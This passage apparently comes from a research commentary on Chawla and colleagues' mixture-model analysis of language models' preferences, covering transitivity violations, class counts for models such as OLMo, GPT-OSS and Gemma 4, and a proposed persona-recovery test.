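Chawla and colleagues repeated their transitivity test within each of the eight conditions. Every language model still violated strong stochastic transitivity more than their equal-noise model allows, but larger excesses didn't consistently go with more classes. OLMo's answers about half-lives had one of the largest excesses (0.077), yet the mixture found a single class. GPT-OSS's answers on the moral dilemmas had an excess of only 0.026, and the mixture found almost four classes. All eight fits with an effective class count of 1.00 came from answers that failed the transitivity test. Either the mixture missed some classes, or something else caused the violations, such as unequal noise between options.

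In the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4's single class resembled the largest class in human answers, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Both tended to spare children and pregnant women. A second human class, with a weight of 26%, tended to spare doctors and executives. The human data combine votes from many people, so those classes may reflect disagreement between people rather than several utilities within one person.

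Chawla and colleagues' mixture model draws a new class for every answer, so it can't show whether a class persists across answers. A stronger test would keep the prompt fixed, ask several questions in each context, and run the same procedure on contexts with known personas, with the persona labels hidden. If the test recovered the personas but found only one class in the ordinary contexts, the personas' size and distinctness would indicate how large a hidden class it could have missed.
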